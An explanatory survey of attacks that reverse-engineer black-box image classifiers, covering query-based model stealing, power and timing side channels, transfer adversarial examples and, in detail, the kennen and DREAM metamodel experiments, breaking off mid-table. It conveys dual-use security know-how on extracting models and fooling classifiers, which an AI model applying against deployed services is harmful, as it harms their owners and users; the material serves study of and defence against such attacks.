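# Reverse-engineering black-box neural classifiers from their outputs and side channels

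## What a deployed classifier reveals, and to whom

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or emails into spam and legitimate mail. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. Companies that deploy a classifier usually let customers send it inputs and receive answers, but not look inside it. Security researchers call such a model a black box, and call it a white box if the attacker knows everything about it.

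Reverse-engineering a black-box classifier means working out some of what its owner has kept secret. The clues come from the classifier's outputs and from the chip that runs it, because the chip's running time, power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary with the work it does. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) links the problem to machine-learning-as-a-service, in which a cloud platform sells predictions, typically at a price per query. Anyone with an account can probe the model through the same interface that ordinary customers use.

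### One small classifier

Take a classifier that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers, and its task is to pick one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, trained thousands of these on a common plan. Convolutional layers come first. Each slides small grids of numbers (kernels) across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so that it responds to local patterns such as edges. Fully connected layers follow, in which every unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before. A neuron's output is

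$$y = g\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are its inputs, the $w_i$ its weights, $b$ its bias and $g$ a fixed non-linear function. A common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero.

A network's architecture is the types, sizes and order of its layers and how they connect. Its parameters are the weights and biases learned in training. The digit classifiers of Oh and colleagues had between roughly 16,000 and 2 million parameters. Hyperparameters are settings the designer picks, such as kernel size (3 by 3 or 5 by 5, for instance) or batch size, the number of images training processes before each adjustment of the weights. Kernel size is also part of the architecture, so anyone who opens the finished model can read it off. Batch size can't be read off this way because it only influences the weights. Oh and colleagues use a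 wider term, model attribute, for any describable property of a trained model, including its training data. They predicted attributes with a metamodel, a classifier that takes another model's outputs as its input.

What does a user of the digit classifier get to see? The last layer produces ten raw scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$, known as logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

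$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a smudged 7, the service might return a probability for each digit, such as 0.90 for "7", 0.07 for "1" and 0.02 for "9", with the remainder spread over the others. It might instead return only the ranking, 7 before 1 before 9, or only the label "7". Each of these outputs reveals less than the one before. Two networks that both answer "7", for example, can assign different probabilities to every digit. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the label.

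### Who can observe what

An attacker's weakest position is query access over a network, which allows only submitting inputs and reading the predictions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Query access is plausibly available to paying customers, rivals posing as customers, and anyone if the service is free.

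An attacker may instead run software on the same machine as the classifier. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, describe a hostile program that monitors its victim's use of shared resources such as cache memory, a small, fast store whose response time depends on what other programs have just loaded. The attacker could be another tenant of a rented server or the maker of an app on the same phone. Méndez Real and Salvador also describe attacks that use software to take physical measurements. Some devices have built-in power sensors, and a program with permission to read them can measure power use without the attacker being near the device.

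Physical possession gives the most access. A company that ships a classifier inside a camera or a car gives every buyer, possibly including a competitor, the chip that runs it. Cloud operators have the same access to the machines they host. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of physical attacks on neural networks, gives the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine.

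The attacker in these studies records a device's side channels while the device runs, without breaking or disturbing it. A side channel is information that a computation gives off unintentionally, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emission. A trace is one recorded measurement of a computation, in practice a long list of readings in time order. A change from one kind of operation to another can be visible by eye on a graph of a trace. Finer differences, down to those caused by the value of a single number, usually need statistics over many traces.

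Attacks that use physical access still depend on other conditions. The threat model that Horváth and colleagues drew from the published physical attacks assumes that the target has no countermeasures and that the attacker can practise on a second, identical device. To recover the parameters, the attacker must also know the inputs and either know the architecture or recover it first. NIST would call some of these attacks grey-box, its term for anything between full knowledge and almost none.

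### What the attacker may want

An attacker might want only a few attributes of the network, such as the number of layers and the kernel size. These may reveal a trade secret or make a later attack easier, but they do not include the weights, so the attacker cannot use them to classify images.

The next two aims both concern a working copy of the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them by what the copy has to match. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy's label $\hat f(x)$ for an input $x$ matches the correct label $y$. Fidelity is the probability that $\hat f(x)$ matches the target's label $f(x)$, mistakes included. If the target gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, a copy that gets all 10,000 right is the better classifier but disagrees with the target on 500 images. Another copy with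 the same score as the target could disagree with it on 1,000 images, if its 500 errors fall on different images.

Whether an attacker needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. A thief who wants to stop paying for predictions needs accuracy and has no use for the target's errors. An attacker who is studying the target to fool it later needs fidelity, which means a copy that behaves as the target does, including its errors.

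An attacker can train an accurate copy of a classifier with few queries. With 250 queries to a classifier of house-number photographs, Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy that scored 95.82%, against 97.36% for the target, though they generously gave their attacker the target's training images without the labels. Fidelity, meaning how often the copy and the target give the same answer, was harder to achieve. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they gave the attacker the target's exact training set and trained ten copies on the target's answers. The copies agreed with the target on about 93.4% of test images and 60.2% of images of random noise. Matching the random choices in the target's training, so that only tiny irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic remained, raised agreement on test images to just 93.7%. Since the models were about 90% accurate, that is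 not a very close match. They treat the result as a ceiling for copies made by training, but they tested only one data set and one training method, so the ceiling may well be different for other models.

Functional equivalence is stricter than high fidelity because the two networks must give the same output on every possible input, including inputs nobody would ever send. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this can be very hard to achieve by constructing small networks whose output is zero except in a tiny region of the input space. The number of queries needed to find that region grows exponentially with the width of the network. Deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method is fast in every case.

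No number of queries can determine the exact stored weights of a ReLU network, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, but halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does adding a dead neuron that never contributes, which means even a functionally equivalent copy may have layers of the wrong size. Outputs can at best narrow the target to the set of networks that compute the same function. A side channel can reveal more, because the chip has to handle the stored weights themselves.

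### Secrecy and correct answers are separate things to protect

Confidentiality means that the model stays secret, and integrity means that nobody alters it or steers it into wrong answers. All the aims above are attacks on confidentiality. Copying a classifier's weights, for example, does not change how it works. NIST classifies the theft of weights or architecture under "privacy", but notes that traditional cybersecurity would use the term "confidentiality".

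The usual attack on the integrity of a deployed classifier is the adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person would still recognize it, such as an altered stop sign, but the model misclassifies it. The standard methods for making one use the model's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Computing gradients requires the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, which involves training a surrogate model whose gradients the attacker can compute, making adversarial examples on that model, and sending them to the target. The attack works when the two models have similar boundaries between classes.

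A loss of confidentiality can therefore lead to a loss of integrity, but an attacker can compromise integrity without it. NIST also lists attacks that search for an adversarial example by querying the target directly, with no surrogate, so keeping every weight secret does not rule them out. It reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Where the methods came from

Side-channel attacks began in cryptography, before they were a concern for neural networks. An encryption algorithm can be secure in theory and still leak its key when a real computer runs it. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed how to recover secret keys from how long a computation takes. The computation works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication wherever the bit is 1. An attacker who knows the messages can guess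 the next bit, calculate how long that step would have taken for each message, and subtract the result from the measured times. The remaining times vary less if the guess is right and more if it is wrong. In a trial with groups of 250 timings, the right guess left less variation than the wrong one in 88.5% of cases.

Three years later, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun did something similar with power consumption in *Differential Power Analysis*. They guessed part of a key, used the guess to predict one bit inside the computation, and sorted the power traces into two groups by the predicted value. If the guess is right, the groups' averages differ at the moments when the chip handles that bit, whereas a wrong guess sorts the traces arbitrarily and the averages nearly coincide. They reported extracting keys from almost 50 products. For a neural network, the weights take the place of the key. Later attacks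 on weights rely on a refinement called correlation analysis, which ranks guesses by how well the signal each one predicts matches the traces.

Extraction through the front door got its best-known demonstration from Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers that outputs

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

If a logistic regression model returns its confidence $f(x)$, each answer gives a linear equation in the weights $w$ and bias $\beta$, $w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)}$. With $d$ input features there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable queries determine them all. "Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" reports that this took 41 queries on average across its data sets. It also reports copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy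 matched the target on every input tested.

Neural networks were harder to copy, because their equations are nonlinear and the attacker has to fit a solution step by step. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. This is far above the 93% that Jagielski and colleagues later found, but the network was tiny and the attacker had full probabilities and five queries for every unknown parameter. Extraction still worked when the service returned only hard labels, but it needed up to 100 times as many queries. Tramèr and colleagues had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts.

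Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker who sees only a classifier's predicted labels can cause it to misclassify inputs, even using an inaccurate copy of it. They had MetaMind, an online service, train a digit classifier whose design they never saw and which was 94.97% accurate. Starting from 150 images, they trained a surrogate on MetaMind's labels, adding synthetic images over several rounds in the directions where the surrogate's output changed most. The surrogate was only 81.20% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using the surrogate. When they started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate was only 67.00% accurate but still fooled the target 78.72% of the time. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, the misclassification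 rates were 96.19% and 88.94%.

The MetaMind figures, however, come from shifting pixels by 0.3 on a scale where black to white is 1, a noticeable change that still leaves a digit readable. Papernot and colleagues also judged that architecture had a limited effect on transfer, but their own comparison, on a target they had trained locally, shows a sizable difference. Adversarial examples made with a surrogate that shared the target's architecture fooled the target 75.74% of the time, while those made with eight other architectures did so between 43.48% and 65.95% of the time. On that evidence, an attacker who knew the architecture beforehand would have gained between 9.8 and 32.3 percentage points, depending on which architecture they would otherwise have picked.

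## Predicting a model's attributes from its answers: the MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues' attacker had to guess which architecture to give the surrogate. Oh and colleagues asked whether an attacker could instead infer the target's architecture, and some facts about how its owner had trained it, from its answers. They treated this as an ordinary classification problem, with networks as the things to classify. They trained thousands of networks with known attributes, recorded each one's answers to the same images, and trained a metamodel to predict the attributes from the answers. They then tested the metamodel on networks that were not in its training set.

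Ateniese, Felici and colleagues had used the same basic idea earlier, in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), to infer whether a classifier's training data had some statistical property. They built training sets with and without the property, trained a classifier on each, encoded every classifier as a set of feature vectors, and trained a "meta-classifier" to tell the two groups apart. Oh and colleagues also predicted architecture and training procedure, and their metamodel used only the target's answers. Zhao and colleagues now classify metamodel attacks as a separate type of model extraction because these attacks recover a network's design rather than its parameters.

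### A collection of digit classifiers

All the networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set with 60,000 training images. Oh and colleagues chose this task because a digit classifier takes about five minutes to train on a graphics processor. Every network has two to four convolutional layers and two to four fully connected layers.

The networks differ in twelve attributes, eight of which describe the architecture. These eight include the numbers of layers and parameters, the kernel size, and the activation function (the $g$ in the formula for a neuron), which is either ReLU or one of three alternatives. Some networks use max pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Some use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. The last architectural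 attribute is whether the model is an ensemble of several networks that answer jointly.

Two more attributes, the batch size and the algorithm that adjusts the weights (SGD, Adam or RMSprop), describe the training procedure. The last two describe the training data. Each network trained on all of MNIST, one of two halves or one of four quarters. "Data size" is the fraction of MNIST used, and "data split" is which of these seven portions the network trained on.

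Nine of these settings can vary freely, which gives 18,144 combinations. With 1,000 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the training images, there are about 18 million possible networks. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 of them, which took 40 days of processor time. They wanted the collection to resemble the digit classifiers people really use, so they discarded networks with an accuracy below 98% on validation images, which are not used in training. That left 8,582. They then formed ensembles from networks that were identical except for the random seed, bringing the total to 11,282. Unless they state otherwise, they used 5,000 of these to train the metamodel and another 1,000 as black boxes.

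In *Image Manipulation against Learned Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, Oh (2018) argues that a network's accuracy cannot be a strong cue for the metamodel because it barely changes with the attributes. For example, networks with dropout average 98.7% and those without it 98.6%. But accuracy may have helped a little in predicting data size, since networks trained on all of MNIST average 98.9% and those trained on a quarter of it 98.5%.

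### Three metamodels

Oh and colleagues built three metamodels and named them kennen, which means "to know" in German and "to dig out" in Korean.

The simplest, kennen-o, works only on the outputs. It submits a fixed set of $n$ ordinary digit images, chosen at random from the validation images, and always in the same order. With 100 images and ten probabilities for each, the answers make a list of 1,000 numbers. A small neural network takes in this list and gives a separate prediction for each of the 12 attributes. Its training solves

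$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{F}}\, \sum_{a=1}^{12} \mathcal{L}\big(m_\theta^a(r_f),\, y^a\big), \qquad r_f = \big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

Here $f$ is one of the training networks, $\mathcal{F}$ is the distribution they come from, and $r_f$ is the list of $f$'s answers to the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The metamodel has weights $\theta$, its prediction for attribute $a$ is $m_\theta^a$, and the true value is $y^a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the metamodel assigned to the true value. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the total loss over the 12 attributes, averaged over the training networks.

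The choice of images hardly affects kennen-o's accuracy. Oh and colleagues trained it with 100 different random sets of images, and its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points.

With kennen-i there is no second network to interpret the outputs. The method instead searches for a single image to which the digit classifier's own answer reveals the attribute:

$$\min_{x:\,\text{image}}\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{F}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f(x),\, y^a\right)\right]$$

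The loss is the same, but now the image $x$ changes and all the weights stay fixed. The condition under the "min" keeps each pixel between black and white. To detect max pooling, for instance, Oh and colleagues let the digit 1 stand for "has max pooling" and 0 for "does not". They adjusted the image until the training networks with max pooling tended to label it 1 and the others 0. They then submitted the image to a black box and took the label it returned as the prediction, which was right 94.8% of the time.

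The attacker adjusts the image using gradients, as in making an adversarial example, but needs only the gradients of the training networks, which belong to the attacker. The target only has to classify one image. However, each image can reveal only one attribute, which can have at most ten possible values because each value is represented by a different digit. The images also look unnatural, which could make the attack easier to detect.

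The third method, kennen-io, optimises the images and the interpreting network together:

$$\min_{x_1, \dots, x_n:\,\text{images}}\; \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{F}}\, \sum_{a=1}^{12} \mathcal{L}\big(m_\theta^a(r_f),\, y^a\big)$$

Kennen-io adds a second minimisation, over the images, to the kennen-o objective. Training starts with ordinary kennen-o, then alternates between improving the images and improving the weights. Because a network maps the answers to attributes, kennen-io can use many crafted images and predict all 12 attributes at once.

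### What the answers revealed

Oh and colleagues measured class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each value of an attribute. This matters for data size because 56.8% of the networks were trained on only a quarter of MNIST. A metamodel that always answered "a quarter" would be right more than half the time, but its class-balanced accuracy would be 33.3%, no better than chance.

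In the table below, kennen-o and kennen-io used 100 queries and received full probabilities, while kennen-i used one query per attribute and received only the top label. Figures are percentages except in the "rescaled" column, which puts the kennen-o results on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 100.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-o, rescaled | kennen-i | kennen-io |
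|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 4 | 25.0 | 80.6 | 74 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | 2 | 50.0 | 94.6 | 89 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 50.0 | 94.9 | 90 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Kernel size | 2 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 69 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 51 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 3 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 66 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | 8 ranges | 12.5 | 41.7 | 33 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
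| Ensemble | 2 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 8 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Training algorithm | 3 | 33.3 | 71.8 | 58 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 3 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 26 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Data size | 3 | 33.3 | 73.8 | 61 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Data split | 7 | 14.3 | 90.0 | 88 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 34.9 | 73.4 | 59 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

The raw percentages are hard to compare with one another because some attributes are easier to guess than others. The rescaled score is

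$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}} \times 100$$

For dropout, the rescaled score is (94.6 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 89. Batch size and the ensemble attribute have similar raw accuracies, 50.4% and 54.0%, but chance is 33.3% for batch size and 50% for ensembles, so their rescaled scores are about 26 and 8. The metamodel had learned something about batch size but almost nothing about whether the model was an ensemble. The number of parameters has the lowest raw accuracy, 41.7%, but it has eight possible ranges, so this is more than three times the 12.5% expected from guessing.

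The results for training procedure are perhaps the most surprising. Batch size cannot be looked up in a model's weights, yet kennen-o predicted it from the model's answers to 100 digit images. These predictions were better than chance but not reliable. It did considerably better on the training algorithm.

Kennen-o scored 90.0% on data split by choosing among seven portions of MNIST, after seeing the answers of many other networks trained on each portion. The score does not mean that it recovered any training images. It did worse on data size, although the portion determines the size. An accuracy of 90.0% on the portion would imply at least 76.7% on the size, so the 73.8% in the table understates how much information about size the answers contain.

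Kennen-i did remarkably well on max pooling and kernel size for a method that uses one label per attribute. Oh and colleagues conjecture that it suits these two attributes because both affect how a network handles the spatial layout of an image. It was much weaker on the other attributes, and below chance on ensembles. The combined method, kennen-io, had the highest accuracy of the three on every attribute except ensembles, where a version of kennen-o that was given only the ranking of the digits did best, at 62.4%. A ranking can't contain more information than the probabilities behind it, so that version probably did better because of the way it happened to train.

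### Training networks and queries

Both kennen-o and kennen-io became more accurate as Oh and colleagues increased the number of training networks from 100 to 5,000. The gains shrank but had not stopped at 5,000, so more networks would probably have raised the scores further. Extra queries, by contrast, stopped helping after about 500 for kennen-o and 1,000 for kennen-io, and the first 100 gave kennen-o most of the benefit.

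An attacker needs thousands of trained networks before sending the first query, but can then use the same metamodel against any number of similar targets. Each target's operator would see only 100 ordinary pictures of digits. By comparison, Tramèr and colleagues needed thousands of queries to copy even a tiny network.

Researchers have since applied the general approach to models that generate text or images. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) represents each generative model by its responses to a set of queries and gives theoretical guarantees relating the number of queries to the risk of misclassifying the model. No such guarantee exists for kennen, so the number of queries it needs is known only from experiments.

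### How much the form of the answer matters

The main kennen-o results are for targets that return a probability for every digit. Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with less informative answers, again using 100 queries.

| What the target returns | Average accuracy (%) | Dropout (%) | Activation function (%) | Data split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each digit | 73.4 | 94.6 | 80.6 | 90.0 |
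| Digits ranked by probability | 69.7 | 93.8 | 63.7 | 86.6 |
| Least likely digit only | 54.4 | 80.0 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Most likely digit only | 39.5 | 56.9 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| Chance | 34.9 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

Removing the probabilities but keeping the order of the digits lowered average accuracy by less than four points. Dropout was almost as easy to detect as before, so a network's ranking of the wrong digits is enough to show whether it uses dropout. The activation function was much harder to identify without the exact probabilities.

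With hard labels, which name only the most likely digit, kennen-o's average accuracy was 39.5%, only 4.6 points above chance, or about 7 on the rescaled scale. All of these networks classify digits well. A typical one misclassifies one or two images in a hundred, so two networks with quite different attributes will return almost the same 100 labels. Their second choices can differ much more. For a 7, one network may rank 1 second and another 9. When Oh and colleagues gave kennen-o the two most likely digits, its accuracy rose sharply, and each further digit after the third added less.

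This makes one of the paper's claims misleading. Oh and colleagues write in their discussion that 100 single-label outputs reveal a great deal about a black box, but this is based on the 54.4% result for the *least* likely digit, which very few services would have any reason to return. The confusion seems to come from the paper's first version, *Whitening Black-Box Neural Networks* (November 2017), which reported 54.4% as the result for the most likely label. The published version corrected the description and added the correct figure for the most likely label, 39.5%, but kept the claim.

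Hard labels still revealed more when the attacker crafted the images. Kennen-i, which uses one crafted image per attribute, averaged 52.7% across all 12 attributes with 12 hard labels, well above what kennen-o achieved with 100 hard labels on ordinary images. Returning only labels would therefore protect a digit classifier quite well against kennen-o but less well against kennen-i. Oh and colleagues did not report how well kennen-io performs with hard labels.

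Hard labels on ordinary images can sometimes reveal a lot about a model. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) studied classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Standard ImageNet classifiers are only 70% to 85% accurate, so they make many more mistakes than a digit classifier, and there are far more wrong labels they can give. Maho and colleagues gathered over 1,000 models, consisting of 35 well-known networks and modified versions of them, and tried to identify which one was inside a black box that returned only its top one, three or five labels. They chose each image for how well it would narrow down the remaining candidates. When the black box was one of the models on their list, they could often identify it with fewer than three queries. This task is easier than kennen's, because the attacker already has a copy of the model and only needs to recognise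 it. But the result suggests that hard labels did poorly on MNIST in large part because MNIST is so easy.

### Targets unlike the training networks

All the results so far come from a random split of the collection, so the black boxes followed the same distribution as the training networks. Some of them must have differed from a training network only in their random seed. The published procedure also doesn't prevent an ensemble from being a test black box while one of its members is in the training set. A metamodel could therefore score well partly by recognising networks that resemble those it was trained on.

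Oh and colleagues therefore ran a harder test in which the black boxes had attribute values that no training network had. In one case the metamodel trained only on networks with two or three convolutional layers, and every black box had four. They scored the metamodel on the remaining attributes, because it could not reasonably be expected to answer "four" without having seen an example. They reported a normalised accuracy:

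$$\text{N.Acc} = \frac{\text{E.Acc} - \text{Chance}}{\text{R.Acc} - \text{Chance}} \times 100\%$$

E.Acc is the average accuracy on the remaining attributes in the harder test, R.Acc is the average accuracy on the same attributes with the random division, and Chance is the average accuracy from guessing. A result of 100% means the metamodel did as well as with the random division, and 0% means it did no better than guessing.

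| What differed | Training networks | Black boxes | kennen-o (%) | kennen-io (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2 or 3 | 4 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| Convolutional and fully connected layers | 2 or 3 of each | 4 of each | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Training algorithm | SGD or Adam | RMSprop | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| Training algorithm and batch size | SGD or Adam; 64 or 128 | RMSprop; 256 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Data split | Two of the quarters | The other two quarters | 83.5 | 89.3 |
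| Data size | A quarter | Half or all | 81.7 | 86.8 |

The worst kennen-io result, 70.0%, is a normalised accuracy. Average accuracy over the ten remaining attributes is 82.8% with the random division and 35.2% by chance, so the result corresponds to an accuracy of about 68.5% in the harder test. That is a clear drop from the random division but still far above chance, so the metamodel can't have relied only on recognising nearly identical models.

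When one attribute had an unfamiliar value, kennen-io lost between 8% and 13% of its advantage over chance. When two did, it lost 19% or 30%. Oh and colleagues conclude that failing to cover a few attributes is "not too damaging". This is fair for one attribute but more debatable for two, and they did not test more than two. A real target could easily differ from the attacker's training networks in many ways at once. The scoring is also somewhat generous, because it leaves out the attributes that the metamodel is bound to get wrong. A real attacker would get answers for those too, such as "three convolutional layers" for a network with four, with no sign that they were unreliable.

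In all of these tests, kennen-io kept more of its advantage than kennen-o did, by roughly four to six points. This may seem surprising, since kennen-io's images were tailored to the training networks. Oh and colleagues call the result intriguing and leave the explanation to future work.

### Why the answers contain this information

Oh and colleagues only partly explain why a digit classifier's answers reveal attributes such as its batch size. They used t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat map, to plot 1,000 black boxes by their answers to 100 images, with similar answers close together. Networks with dropout formed visible clusters, as did those with the Tanh activation function and those trained with RMSprop. Most other attributes showed no clear pattern on the map, presumably because the pattern needs more than two dimensions, but kennen-o could still predict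 many of them. With kennen-io's crafted images, the networks separated more clearly by max pooling and kernel size, the two attributes it predicted most accurately.

Oh and colleagues also found that when the metamodels got the number of layers wrong, they confused two with three or three with four more often than two with four. The errors for batch size and number of parameters followed a similar pattern. This suggests that a network's answers change gradually as it gets deeper or larger, and that the metamodels used this gradual change. If they had relied on accidental quirks of each group, the errors would have no reason to fall mostly on neighbouring values. The pattern does not explain what about a deeper network changes its answers, and Oh and colleagues say a full explanation is beyond the scope of their paper.

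Later evidence bears on the question without testing kennen itself. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks with 2,296 different configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models. They described every model purely by the probabilities it gave for a common set of images, and measured the distance between two models $u$ and $v$ as

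$$d_B(u, v) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\, p_v^n(c)}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that model $u$ gives to class $c$ for image $n$. The distance is zero if the two models give identical probabilities for every image, and it grows as they diverge.

Each model is a point in a space of about 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map captured 76% of the structure of the distances between models. Within this narrow region, networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths as they trained, which fits well with kennen's success at predicting architecture. But Mao and colleagues also found that the details of the optimisation method made little difference to the path, which fits less well with kennen's 71.8% accuracy at predicting the training algorithm.

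The two findings are compatible, since a difference can be small and still be consistent enough for a metamodel to learn. Mao and colleagues described the broad shape of the whole training process, mostly from the networks' answers to their own training images, while Oh and colleagues trained a classifier to find any difference between finished networks. Still, if training details affect the answers only slightly, predictions of those details are likely to be more fragile than predictions of architecture. The extrapolation tests give weak evidence of this, since scores were lowest when the training algorithm and batch size were both unfamiliar, although those scores measure how well the metamodel predicted the other ten attributes.

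### Conditions behind the results

The digit classifiers are very small by current standards, and Oh and colleagues say these classifiers are not fully representative of learned models in general. They lacked the resources to train thousands of large networks. On ImageNet, they used 19 ready-made networks and predicted only which of five architecture families each belonged to, so the evidence that kennen can recover a dozen attributes at once comes entirely from MNIST.

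The experiment also gave the attacker a good deal of knowledge in advance. The target and training networks were built to the same plan, so the attacker already knew that the target was a convolutional network with two to four layers of each kind and only had to work out the details. A metamodel of this sort chooses from a fixed set of options and can't identify a feature outside that set. All the networks were trained with the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the same number of passes through the training data. The owner of a real classifier would probably have chosen different values, and the experiment does not show how much that would matter.

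Above all, the attacker had the target's training data. Even in the tests with unfamiliar data, the metamodel trained on networks that had learned from other parts of MNIST, where the digits have the same format and come from the same source. *DREAM* (2024) addresses the harder case where the attacker must train on images in a different style from the target's.

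## Predicting attributes when the training data is unknown

An outsider seldom has the training data that Oh and colleagues gave their attacker. The first version of *DREAM*, from July 2023, reports how kennen performs without it. The researchers trained a kennen metamodel on networks that had learned from cartoons, then applied it to three targets with the same architecture and the same seven classes, one trained on cartoons, one on photographs and one on sketches. Average accuracy was about 80% for the cartoon target and about 40% for the other two, no better than guessing.

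### Why new data hides the architecture

A metamodel predicts a target's attributes from a long list of output probabilities, nearly all of which are affected by the target's training data. A network trained on cartoons may give the correct label a high probability for a cartoon horse and a low one for a photographed horse, while a network trained on photographs may do the opposite. Dropout or a different kernel size changes the same probabilities, but often by less. Kennen-o can predict which portion of MNIST a target was trained on even though the portions look much alike, which suggests that training data has a strong effect on the outputs.

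Suppose that, among the cartoon networks, those with dropout give slightly less confident answers to the query images. The metamodel learns to treat low confidence as a sign of dropout. A network trained on sketches may give low-confidence answers to all of these images, in which case the metamodel will predict dropout whether or not the network has it. The architecture may still affect the answers, but the metamodel relies on a cue that does not reveal that effect in this network.

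### How DREAM separates the two

DREAM treats this as generalising to an unseen domain, where a domain is a particular kind of data, such as sketches. The attacker collects images in several styles, all with the target's labels, and trains thousands of networks on each style. Every network then classifies the same 100 images, drawn equally from the styles. With seven classes, each network's outputs form a list of 700 probabilities.

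A small network called the generator, $G$, compresses each list into 128 numbers, or features. For each domain $j$ there is also a discriminator, $D^j$, which estimates the probability that a set of features came from a network trained on that domain. The two train against each other:

$$\min_{G} \max_{D^j}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O^j}\big[\log D^j(G(x))\big] + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O^i}\big[\log\big(1 - D^j(G(x))\big)\big]$$

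Here $x$ is one network's list of outputs, and $O^j$ is the collection of such lists from domain $j$. The discriminator raises the total by identifying its own domain, and the generator lowers it by making the domains indistinguishable.

The generator could satisfy this adversarial objective by producing the same 128 numbers for every network, but those numbers would carry no information about the attributes. The full objective therefore adds the prediction error of nine metamodels, each of which predicts one attribute from the generator's output features. This trains the generator to remove information about the training data while keeping information about the attributes. To analyse a target, the attacker submits the same 100 images, passes the target's outputs through the generator and uses the metamodels to predict the nine attributes. Features that are similar across the attacker's domains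 may not be similar in the target's domain, so the method has to be tested experimentally.

### How well it works

The extended version of *DREAM* tests the method on two groups of data. PACS contains photographs, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, and MEDU combines four sets of handwritten digits: MNIST, EMNIST, DIDA and USPS. For each domain, the researchers used 5,000 networks for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Eight of the nine attributes come from kennen's list, and the ninth is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. In each test, the target's unknown training data came from one domain, and the attacker's data came from the others in the same group.

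The baselines were a standard classifier (a support vector machine), four existing methods for generalising to unseen domains, and a variant of kennen trained on the combined answers from all the attacker's domains. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Chance is 39.8%, and the last column again rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 100.

| Target's training data | Kennen variant | Best other baseline | DREAM | DREAM, rescaled |
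|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 47.5 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 21 |
| Cartoons | 45.9 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 15 |
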